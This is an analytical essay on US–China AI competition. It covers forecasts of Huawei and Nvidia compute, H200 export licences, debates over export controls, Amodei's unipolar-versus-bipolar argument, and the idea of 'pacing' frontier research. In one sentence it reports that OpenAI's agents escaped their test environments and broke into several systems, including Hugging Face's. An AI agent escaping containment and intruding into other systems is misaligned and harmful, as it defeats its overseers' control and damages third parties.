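The best-known forecasts compare Huawei's yearly output of compute with Nvidia's as a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States. The comparison omits other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, which supply about a fifth of China's domestically made AI compute, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire forecast that Huawei would produce 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from his *high* case, which assumes twice as many Huawei chips as his median case, though people often quote them as his central forecast. Both cases assume that Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increases production by 50% in each of the next two years.

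| Forecast | Assumption about Huawei | Output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 0.8, 2 and 4 million chips in 2025, 2026 and 2027 | 5%, 4% and 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 0.4, 1 and 2 million chips | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips, with memory from every source | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, through 2028 | Chinese HBM only | About 1% |
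| Epoch AI, 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11% |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | Over 5 million 910Cs, with unlimited HBM | About 17%, using Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia |

McGuire's high case assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, which he described as twice the highest public estimates for 2025. But Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI later settled on 800,000. McGuire was therefore probably too pessimistic about Huawei's numbers, but this does little to weaken his conclusion, because Huawei's share was so small that it would still be small if doubled.

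The last row shows how much the HBM controls limit Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic than McGuire about China's ability to make logic dies, and they think Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That is over three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual production. Even that would give Huawei only about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

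More memory does not close Huawei's compute gap with Nvidia because the gap is the difference in memory multiplied by the difference in computing power per gigabyte. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, CXMT's expansion cuts the difference in memory to 11-fold, but Nvidia's faster chips raise the difference in computing power per gigabyte to ninefold, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much in total.

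Smuggling on the scale of the 11% scenario would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. By this measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

These forecasts are not fully independent, since Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's expansion from SemiAnalysis. They also depend on Nvidia's growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which would require customers to keep spending at an extraordinary rate. But even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, Huawei's 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 would still be less than 5% of it.

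If Chinese factories supply only a few per cent of the world's new compute, domestic production alone would bring China's share of the world's compute down towards that level. Until at least 2028, however, its share will depend much more on how many foreign chips Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent.

### What became of the H200 licences

Washington can shrink the gap much faster by allowing chip exports than Huawei can by making chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make on its own in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

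Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US government approved more than 879,000, including some from AMD, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If the AMD chips are about as fast as the H200, which counts as one H100-equivalent, the government approved roughly as much compute in six months as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

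Few of these chips have reached Chinese data centres, mainly because of Beijing. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese officials were planning at the time to let companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why. In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips but remained committed to self-sufficiency.

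ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep the chips, but it does not have enough power to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

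Nvidia then stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, announced this on 17 November without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

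The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, because each chip would have cost $4,000, less than a tenth of the H100's original price. Sales before that quarter can't explain the difference if exports were still minimal in mid-July. Either Nvidia recorded many of the sales elsewhere or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believed. If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing could let the chips in and add as much compute as Huawei makes in eight months.

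In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, and sellers face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. If the rule ended renting altogether, the 14% share that ChinaTalk estimated for early 2026 would fall to about 9%. But identifying customers does not by itself cut them off, so the effect will depend on which licences the government refuses.

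### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, has argued for years that the controls will backfire. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but the argument does not depend on its motives.

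A Chinese company that cannot buy chips from Nvidia has to buy them from Huawei or another domestic supplier. Its purchases fund the development of better chips, and its engineers find faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks this could become a self-reinforcing cycle, because Chinese labs are short of compute, write code close to the hardware and may share their model designs with Huawei more freely than American labs do with Nvidia. The export controls also give Beijing a reason to subsidise the whole supply chain.

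Some of the evidence fits. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, the year the AI chip controls began. In 2024 it spent $7.3 billion, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion.

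McGuire replies that Huawei's difficulties are evidence that the controls work. Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make, because it is short of memory and advanced equipment. Extra Nvidia chips would therefore mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei chips. China also wanted its own chips long before 2022. A 2017 government plan had already listed hardware as one of the country's weak points in AI.

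Beijing's limits on buying the H200 fit poorly with both Huang's and McGuire's views. Huang's argument depends on Chinese companies staying reliant on Nvidia if Washington lets them buy its chips, but Beijing has limited their purchases anyway. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. But when China was allowed to buy better ones, it still kept most of them out, so protecting domestic chipmakers seems to be a real aim.

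The objection is also much stronger against controls on finished chips than against controls on HBM and equipment. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on memory stops Huawei from supplying them. Over the next few years, the second effect is clearly larger. The objection is stronger for the 2030s, when the factories and tools China is paying for now should be producing at scale. Nobody can say how much of that investment Beijing would have made without the controls.

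### Electricity and Taiwan

China's ample electricity does little to relieve its chip shortage. McGuire counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. That power lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips, but it does not give them more chips. Huawei's Horinger campus gets about 476 H100-equivalents of compute from each megawatt. At that efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, and China will have over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of the year.

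American companies have the opposite problem. SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and at that rate Nvidia's 2026 output needs about 20 gigawatts. Companies may have to wait for a grid connection, and local voters can delay or block a data centre.

Because the stock of chips is growing, a delay in powering new ones would considerably reduce working compute. If every new American chip had to wait an extra six months for power while Chinese chips did not, the working American stock would be smaller by a factor of √2.6, or about 1.6. An 11 to 1 lead would fall to about 7 to 1, but the ratio would then stop falling unless the delays kept getting longer. A company that cannot build in Virginia can build in another state or abroad. Its chips abroad would still count as American by owner, though not by location. More efficient chips would also reduce the power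 needed. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If that holds in practice and Colossus 2 is typical of the previous generation, Nvidia's much larger output in 2028 would need only about 16 gigawatts.

A disruption in Taiwan is a greater danger to the American lead than the power grid. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a war or blockade that closed its Taiwanese factories would cut off most new American compute. American companies should have about 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, if they still hold 70% of a world stock that has grown 2.6-fold from 20 million. Huawei makes less than 1 million a year, so China would not catch up quickly even if the United States could add no more.

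Wear would matter more in that case, since nobody could replace the chips that failed. If a tenth of its chips failed every year, the United States would lose 3.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year, four times what Huawei makes. China would suffer as well. Most of the Nvidia chips it buys, smuggles or rents come from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets network switches and processors made there through shell companies. But SMIC could keep working, so a long interruption would favour China.

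### Before and after 2030

Barring a war over Taiwan or a large reversal in American policy, the compute gap should last at least through 2028. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia would still produce more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei can with Chinese HBM, even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Most of the factories that will be running in 2028 already exist or are under construction. If the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are right that AI will do all AI research by then, the United States will still have its compute advantage when that happens.

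Forecasts for 2030 are less certain. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese companies devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would produce 6 to 9% as much as Nvidia in 2030.

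Huawei's main hope for the following years is LogicFolding, its technique of stacking layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. By 2031 it wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by stacking 5-nanometre dies. Huawei reports that its first partly folded phone chip, from 2026, is 54% denser than its predecessor and uses 41% less power.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. Both dies in a stack have to work, so if 70% of dies work, 49% of pairs do, and if 12% work, about 1% of pairs do. Stacked dies also trap heat, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts where a phone chip uses perhaps ten. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack dies made with a much denser process. But China is already strong in chip packaging, and most of the machines that bond dies together fall outside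 the export controls. At the end of 2025, China accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

Even analysts who think the controls are working expect China to be stronger in the 2030s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 but could do so later through stacking, better software, a more advanced process and much higher production. Patel and colleagues, who want stricter controls, warn against underestimating Chinese manufacturing. China's electricity supply would then become an advantage, because China could power new chips as fast as its factories made them.

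The American head start might offer little protection once China begins to take half of all additions to the world's compute. Suppose China has 10% of the total at that point. If the total is still growing 2.5-fold a year, China will have 47% after three years. If growth has slowed to 30% a year, China will have only 32%, because older American chips will remain a larger share of the total.

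## Whether export controls decide between a unipolar and a bipolar world

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people asked whether there was still any point in limiting chip sales to China. A week later, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the limits mattered more than ever, because they would decide whether the world became *unipolar*, where only the United States and its allies have very powerful AI, or *bipolar*, where both the United States and China have it.

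### Amodei's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China's own chips will not be competitive any time soon, so China can get millions of good chips only from abroad.
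4. Only well-enforced export controls can prevent that.
5. If China gets the chips, the world will be bipolar. If it doesn't, the world will be unipolar, at least for a time.
6. Because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

Amodei concludes that export controls are the most important factor in deciding between the two worlds.

He thinks this argument holds despite cheap models like DeepSeek's, because companies reinvest whatever they save. If a new method lets $5 million of training do what used to take $10 million, a company will usually still spend the $10 million and get a smarter model. Better methods therefore bring powerful AI sooner, but the leaders want as many chips as before.

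Amodei was much less sure of the last two steps than of the others. He wrote that American companies would "definitely" have the chips, but he called it unclear whether a unipolar world would last and said only that a lasting lead was possible.

He feared a bipolar world because he did not expect it to stay balanced. If both countries had equally good AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses, and it has a large industrial base to build the weapons. He thought this could give China a commanding lead in everything. In a footnote he added that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that American companies could rent their models to Chinese customers for work like drug development and refuse requests for help with weapons.

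### Has this AI arrived, and did it need millions of chips?

The AI that Amodei described has not quite arrived, but 2027 is still ahead. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. But when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work in November, none met its standard for employees.

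Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the date will keep moving. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 became 2028 in Anthropic's next version of the argument, and that since 2017 he has heard people predict AGI within two years. The change so far is small, and Amodei had also told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest.

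Amodei was right about how many chips American companies would have and that they would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic each have the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s. Matching that with B300s would take about 1.8 million of them, which would cost about $72 billion at $40,000 each.

However, a company may need millions of chips to build such a model *first* and far fewer to build it later. Amodei himself guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Suppose an American company with 4.5 million H100-equivalents reaches his threshold. ByteDance's Seed team has about 875,000, or a fifth as many. If it learned the new methods but added no chips, it would need about 14 months to follow:

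12 × ln(4.5 ÷ 0.875) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 14 months

An average leading Chinese developer, with about 325,000, would need 23 months. Chinese developers have actually stayed closer than that, partly by learning from American models. So a shortage of chips seems only to delay a country's powerful AI, which is a much weaker effect than preventing it.

### Did China get millions of chips?

Amodei wrote about American companies with millions of chips each, but about China as a whole. The answer depends on whether one counts chips by company or by country, and on whether a slow chip counts as much as a fast one.

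| What one counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips of any speed: legal Nvidia purchases, plus Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 | About 4.2 million |
| Compute that Chinese companies could use in early 2026 | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Compute located in China in early 2026 | 1.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Five leading Chinese developers combined, late 2026 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| ByteDance's Seed, late 2026 | 0.9 million H100-equivalents |
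| DeepSeek, late 2026 | 0.09 million H100-equivalents |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, late 2026 | 4.5 million H100-equivalents each |

China got millions of chips, but about 1.5 million of them were slow H20s. In H100-equivalents, all Chinese companies together could use only about 1.6 times as much compute in early 2026 as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. No Chinese developer has even one million H100-equivalents. If making the first such model takes millions of them in one project, China does not have enough and would have to merge its leading developers' compute even to get close.

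In a January 2025 footnote, Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected export controls to make the gap "grow greatly". The gap did grow as he predicted, and by late 2026 OpenAI had about 51 times DeepSeek's compute. But DeepSeek was no longer the best-equipped Chinese developer, and OpenAI had only about five times as much compute as Seed.

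He was less accurate about smuggling. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At the price he used for DeepSeek's chips, about $20,000 each, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes to $13 billion. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues, 2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at $10 billion. However, prosecutors and reporters have since uncovered part of the trade.

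None of this refutes Amodei's claim about *well-enforced* controls, because the United States never had them. It allowed H20 sales until April 2025, although Amodei wanted them banned, and it set no limit on how many chips Chinese companies could rent. The applications to sell 3.4 million chips to China in 2026 suggest how much the controls were holding back. If those chips were about as fast as an H100, they would have more than doubled the compute available to Chinese companies.

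### Were the controls the only obstacle?

In 2026, Beijing itself kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, so Amodei's claim that only export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips did not hold that year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already pointed out in February that Beijing could approve imports selectively or require buyers to take Chinese chips as well.

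Money is another obstacle. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital, as well as the chips, to compete. DeepSeek or Moonshot could hardly afford $72 billion of hardware even if Nvidia were free to sell it. But ByteDance and Alibaba could draw on their other businesses, and the Chinese government could also pay. Without controls, China would therefore probably have had much more compute, held by a few large companies, but still less than the United States.

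About a million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents were rented abroad. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about rented chips than owned ones, because a government can cut off access to rented chips immediately, while a country that owns enough chips can "make model after model". But he noted that a company keeps any model it has already trained on rented chips, and he wanted large-scale renting stopped eventually. The Commerce Department's new rule did not come until November 2026.

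### One pole or two?

Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months in general ability. If a bipolar world is one where both countries have AI above some fixed level, a lag like that makes the world unipolar for less than a year. That short period could still matter a great deal if AI can find weaknesses in a rival's military networks within weeks, but it would matter much less if armies need years to put a new model to use.

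If polarity depends on how much powerful AI each country can run, the world could be unipolar in economic terms and bipolar in cyber warfare. Amodei describes powerful AI as a country of 10 million people, all at Nobel Prize level in every field. Suppose the United States could run 10 million such minds, and China had the same model but an eighth of the compute. China could then run 1.25 million, which would be far too few to match American output across a whole economy but could be plenty for designing weapons or breaking into computer networks.

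Theft would have much the same effect. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that China would by default be able to steal the first such models almost immediately. A commenter replied that China would still lack the compute to run enough copies. That shortage would keep the world unipolar only if the amount of AI is what matters. Amodei told ChinaTalk that protecting the best models from governments for two years would be hard but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He also thought a thief could run a stolen model quite easily but would have a much harder time using it to build the next one.

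It is also difficult to count the United States and its allies as one pole, because Washington does not always treat them that way. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department barred people who were not US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later. The ban applied to British researchers as well as Chinese ones. Allied governments may conclude that they need their own AI, and there would then be more than two poles.

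### Has the American lead begun to sustain itself?

The United States would have a self-sustaining lead if its better AI sped up its research enough to keep widening the gap. There are signs of such a speed-up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had begun to help build the next generation of AI.

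The lag, measured in months, shows no sign yet of growing. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in October, had a shorter lag than K3 had in July on the index that Raschka uses. Still, a few months of data can't rule out a self-sustaining lead, especially since the difference in ability can grow while the lag in months stays steady. The possibility Amodei raised in 2025 is therefore more plausible than it was, but still only a possibility.

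### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic returned to the argument in May 2026 with *2028*, which again describes two possible futures. In one, the US government tightens the chip controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. Abilities that American companies release that year reach China only in 2029 or 2030.

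In the other future, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. It runs its home market partly on American chips, bought, smuggled or rented, so it can send older Chinese chips abroad. Huawei and Alibaba use those chips to build cheap data centres in poorer countries.

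Anthropic kept Amodei's two-way choice, but it asks how many months behind China will be rather than whether China will have powerful AI at all. It also denies that either side can reach a point where it has won for good. Anthropic now treats distillation, on which Amodei took no position in 2025, as almost as important as chips. It also gives a new reason to fear Chinese AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit.

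The bad scenario closely resembles 2026, since Chinese models are already only a few months behind. Anthropic describes the task as defending an American advantage, which is accurate for compute. But in model quality, the United States would have to double or triple its current lead. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible, so a lead of 24 months could hardly keep growing.

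Anthropic names four fronts in the competition: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first and says that compute matters on every front. But Anthropic treats compute mainly as a means of getting better models, whereas Heim treats it as the lead itself, because it determines how much AI a country can run.

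Suppose that in 2028 Chinese models are three months behind and the United States has eight times China's compute. Heim would call this a large American lead, provided American companies used the compute well. Anthropic would consider it uncomfortably close to its bad scenario. Preventing distillation is also a higher priority for Anthropic, because distillation could wipe out the lead it wants most. Distillation barely affects Heim's argument, which already assumes equally good models. Heim and Anthropic would both stop China from buying or renting American chips in large numbers.

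The US government has moved in both of the directions Anthropic describes. It approved large chip sales to China, and later restricted chip rental and took measures against distillation.

### Agreement with China

Soon after Amodei published his 2025 essay, 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that the United States and China could instead decide not to turn AI into weapons, and that the American government could start with its own companies. OpenAI was already working with the arms maker Anduril. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in China's state media, complained that Anthropic's 2028 paper recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. That is only partly fair, because Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it expects them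 to go better if the United States is well ahead.

In 2025, Amodei expected little from agreements between the US and China because no one can enforce a law on both governments, whereas American companies all have to obey the same laws. He guessed that treaties might make AI 10% safer, which he thought was worthwhile, and that the two governments would do more only if they saw compelling evidence of danger.

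Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes coordination with China on safety the third step of his plan, alongside continued export controls. He also welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither of the two worlds he described in 2025 allowed for both countries having powerful AI and accepting some common limits.

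China probably would not accept limits while the chip controls remain. If the United States wants Chinese cooperation on safety but also restricts China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked the Associated Press in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Ding adds that tighter controls could make an agreement harder to verify if verification depends on devices built into the chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They recommend that the United States threaten further trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides.

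Such a threat works only if China knows what would end it. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that Washington had never decided what its export controls were ultimately meant to achieve. Amodei's answer is to negotiate an international regime from a position of strength and share the benefits. But a Chinese official has no reason to trust that a country with what Amodei called in 2025 a "commanding and long-lasting lead" would share its benefits.

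### Third countries

Most of the world appears in these scenarios only as a market or as a group of allies. Ding argues that no country has an entirely domestic AI industry. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used to offer a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, neither the US nor the Chinese government can withdraw them.

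These countries may also care less about the values behind a model than Anthropic supposes. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet equipment spreads authoritarianism to governments that have not already chosen it. They compare this fear to the earlier American hope that the internet would make China and Russia democratic. The comparison is partly convincing, but a camera network that can recognise faces is more useful to a police state than an internet connection, so AI could have a larger effect than the internet did.

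Open models do not make third countries equal to the two leaders, because those countries would still need chips to run many copies, and American companies sell or own most of the chips. A middle-sized country in this world could have good AI but not enough of it to be a pole.

### From a lead in AI to political dominance

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) what a country would be leading in. He lists a dozen candidates, from cyber defence to manufacturing, and notes that different countries could lead in different ones. A better model does not produce drones by itself, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment.

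This objection is a problem for Amodei in particular, because he relies on the same facts. He thinks China could win a bipolar world because it has a large industrial base. But if industry matters that much when the two countries have equal AI, it must also matter somewhat when one is ahead. Part of an American lead in AI would then offset China's lead in industry, and military power might be fairly balanced even in a world that is unipolar in AI. Amodei can reply only that very powerful AI would outweigh factories or would soon build them.

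Ding doubts Anthropic's expectation that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years". He replies that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Even a team of three engineers at OpenAI that let AI write all its code had to reorganise its work, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. A reader of Ding's article objected that he had not taken seriously the chance of AI improving very fast. Ding does mention that chance, but we can't learn much from his historical cases about a technology that might help plan its own introduction.

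The evidence on which country adopts AI faster is mixed. Ding reports that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and concludes that China is worse at spreading new technology. Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues say that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. Cloud computing is the older technology, so China may have partly overcome the weakness Ding describes.

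Nuclear weapons also make it harder to turn an AI lead into dominance. China can deter even a much stronger opponent as long as some of its missiles would survive an attack. An AI lead would change that only if it let the United States find and destroy those missiles or reliably shoot them down. Amodei is aware of this possibility, since he lists searching for nuclear submarines among the AI uses that American companies should deny to Chinese customers.

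### Could the attempt provoke China?

If Chinese leaders believed that an American lead was about to become permanent, they would have a reason to act before it did. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. Taiwan makes most of the chips that the American lead depends on, so an attack there could also end that lead.

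The danger is greatest in the world Amodei prefers. If Washington announces that it will "lock in" its lead, China has a reason to act before that happens, rather than take the time to catch up as it could if both sides expected the lead to fade. But an attack on Taiwan would cut China off from most of its foreign chips and risk a war with the United States, and neither Bauschard nor the report he cites shows that Chinese leaders are thinking this way. Their behaviour in 2026 suggests they are less alarmed, since they would hardly have left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong if they feared losing everything to American AI within two years.

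American policy seems to harden attitudes among the people who build Chinese models. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year and regrets it, but keeps working because other companies would build the same models anyway. He also especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His first reason doesn't depend on what Anthropic says about China, so the post is better evidence of distrust than of a race that American policy caused.

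### Commercial interests

Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes his proposed curbs to that competition. It speaks for the Chinese state, which has interests of its own, but American critics make the same complaint. In September, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Cheap Chinese models threaten that market. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Amodei called for a strict ban on selling powerful chips to China, action against distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Forkast judged that such rules would favour established companies.

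Anthropic would gain in other ways. Chips are scarce, so those that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers. If Chinese researchers had to rent their most powerful AI, as Amodei suggested, they would rent it from Anthropic and its American competitors.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips to both countries. The American government also has a financial interest in approving H200 sales to China, because the Trump administration negotiated a 25% share of the revenue.

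Amodei and Nvidia disagree less about the facts than their interests would suggest. When ChinaTalk put to him Nvidia's argument that restricting sales creates customers for Huawei, Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up on chips in 10 to 15 years, but he called that period "almost irrelevant" because he expected AI to settle the balance of power by 2030. Ding assumes a longer timetable and reaches the opposite conclusion. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the controls do less good, and the independent Chinese chip industry they encourage develops early enough to affect the balance of power.

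## Whether a compute lead leaves room to slow down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into several systems, including Hugging Face's. The heads of several American AI companies then called for slower AI development. The usual objection is that China would catch up. The strength of that objection depends on what the American lead consists of.

If the lead is six months of model quality, a six-month stop uses it up. A compute lead lets a country do research faster than China, and it can give up some of that speed for years without falling behind. But it can only slow down to China's speed, so its room to slow down depends on how fast China can go.

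### Forethought's case for pacing

Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, defines *pacing* as deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. One way to do this is to cap the compute that laboratories use for research. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead.

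The main argument is that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is several years of compute rather than a few months of research. A leading American laboratory that can do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one could match its rival's speed with a fraction of its own chips, or use twice as much compute for research as its rival and still pull further ahead. The remaining chips could go to safety, security and customers. Even if the two countries' models ended up equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

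Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow development at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This argument is less persuasive for a country than for a company, because a setback at OpenAI doesn't stop Anthropic or Google. A better reason for pacing is that laboratories need time to protect their models from theft.

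### Where the 17 comes from

If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, the United States can match China putting half of its compute into research by using 0.5 units. The United States then has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

The ratio rises from 9 to 17 because China puts half its compute into research, which halves what it can deploy. The United States gains no compute and gives up about 6% of its own to match China's research. If China put only a fifth of its compute into research, the ratio would be (9 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 11 to 1. Since the ratio depends on how China divides its compute, the more useful result is that the United States can match China's research with such a small share of its own.

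The margin is smaller with other inputs. Suppose the United States has *R* times as much compute as China and uses *m* times as much for research, while China still uses half of its compute for research. The ratio of American to Chinese compute left over is then 2*R* − *m*. Because American companies compete and keep their results from each other, the last column of the table assumes that five of them each match all of China's research.

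| National compute ratio | US matches China's research | US spends twice as much | Five companies each match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 8.1 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Impossible |

At anything like today's ratios, the country as a whole has plenty of compute to spare.

### How much one laboratory could slow down

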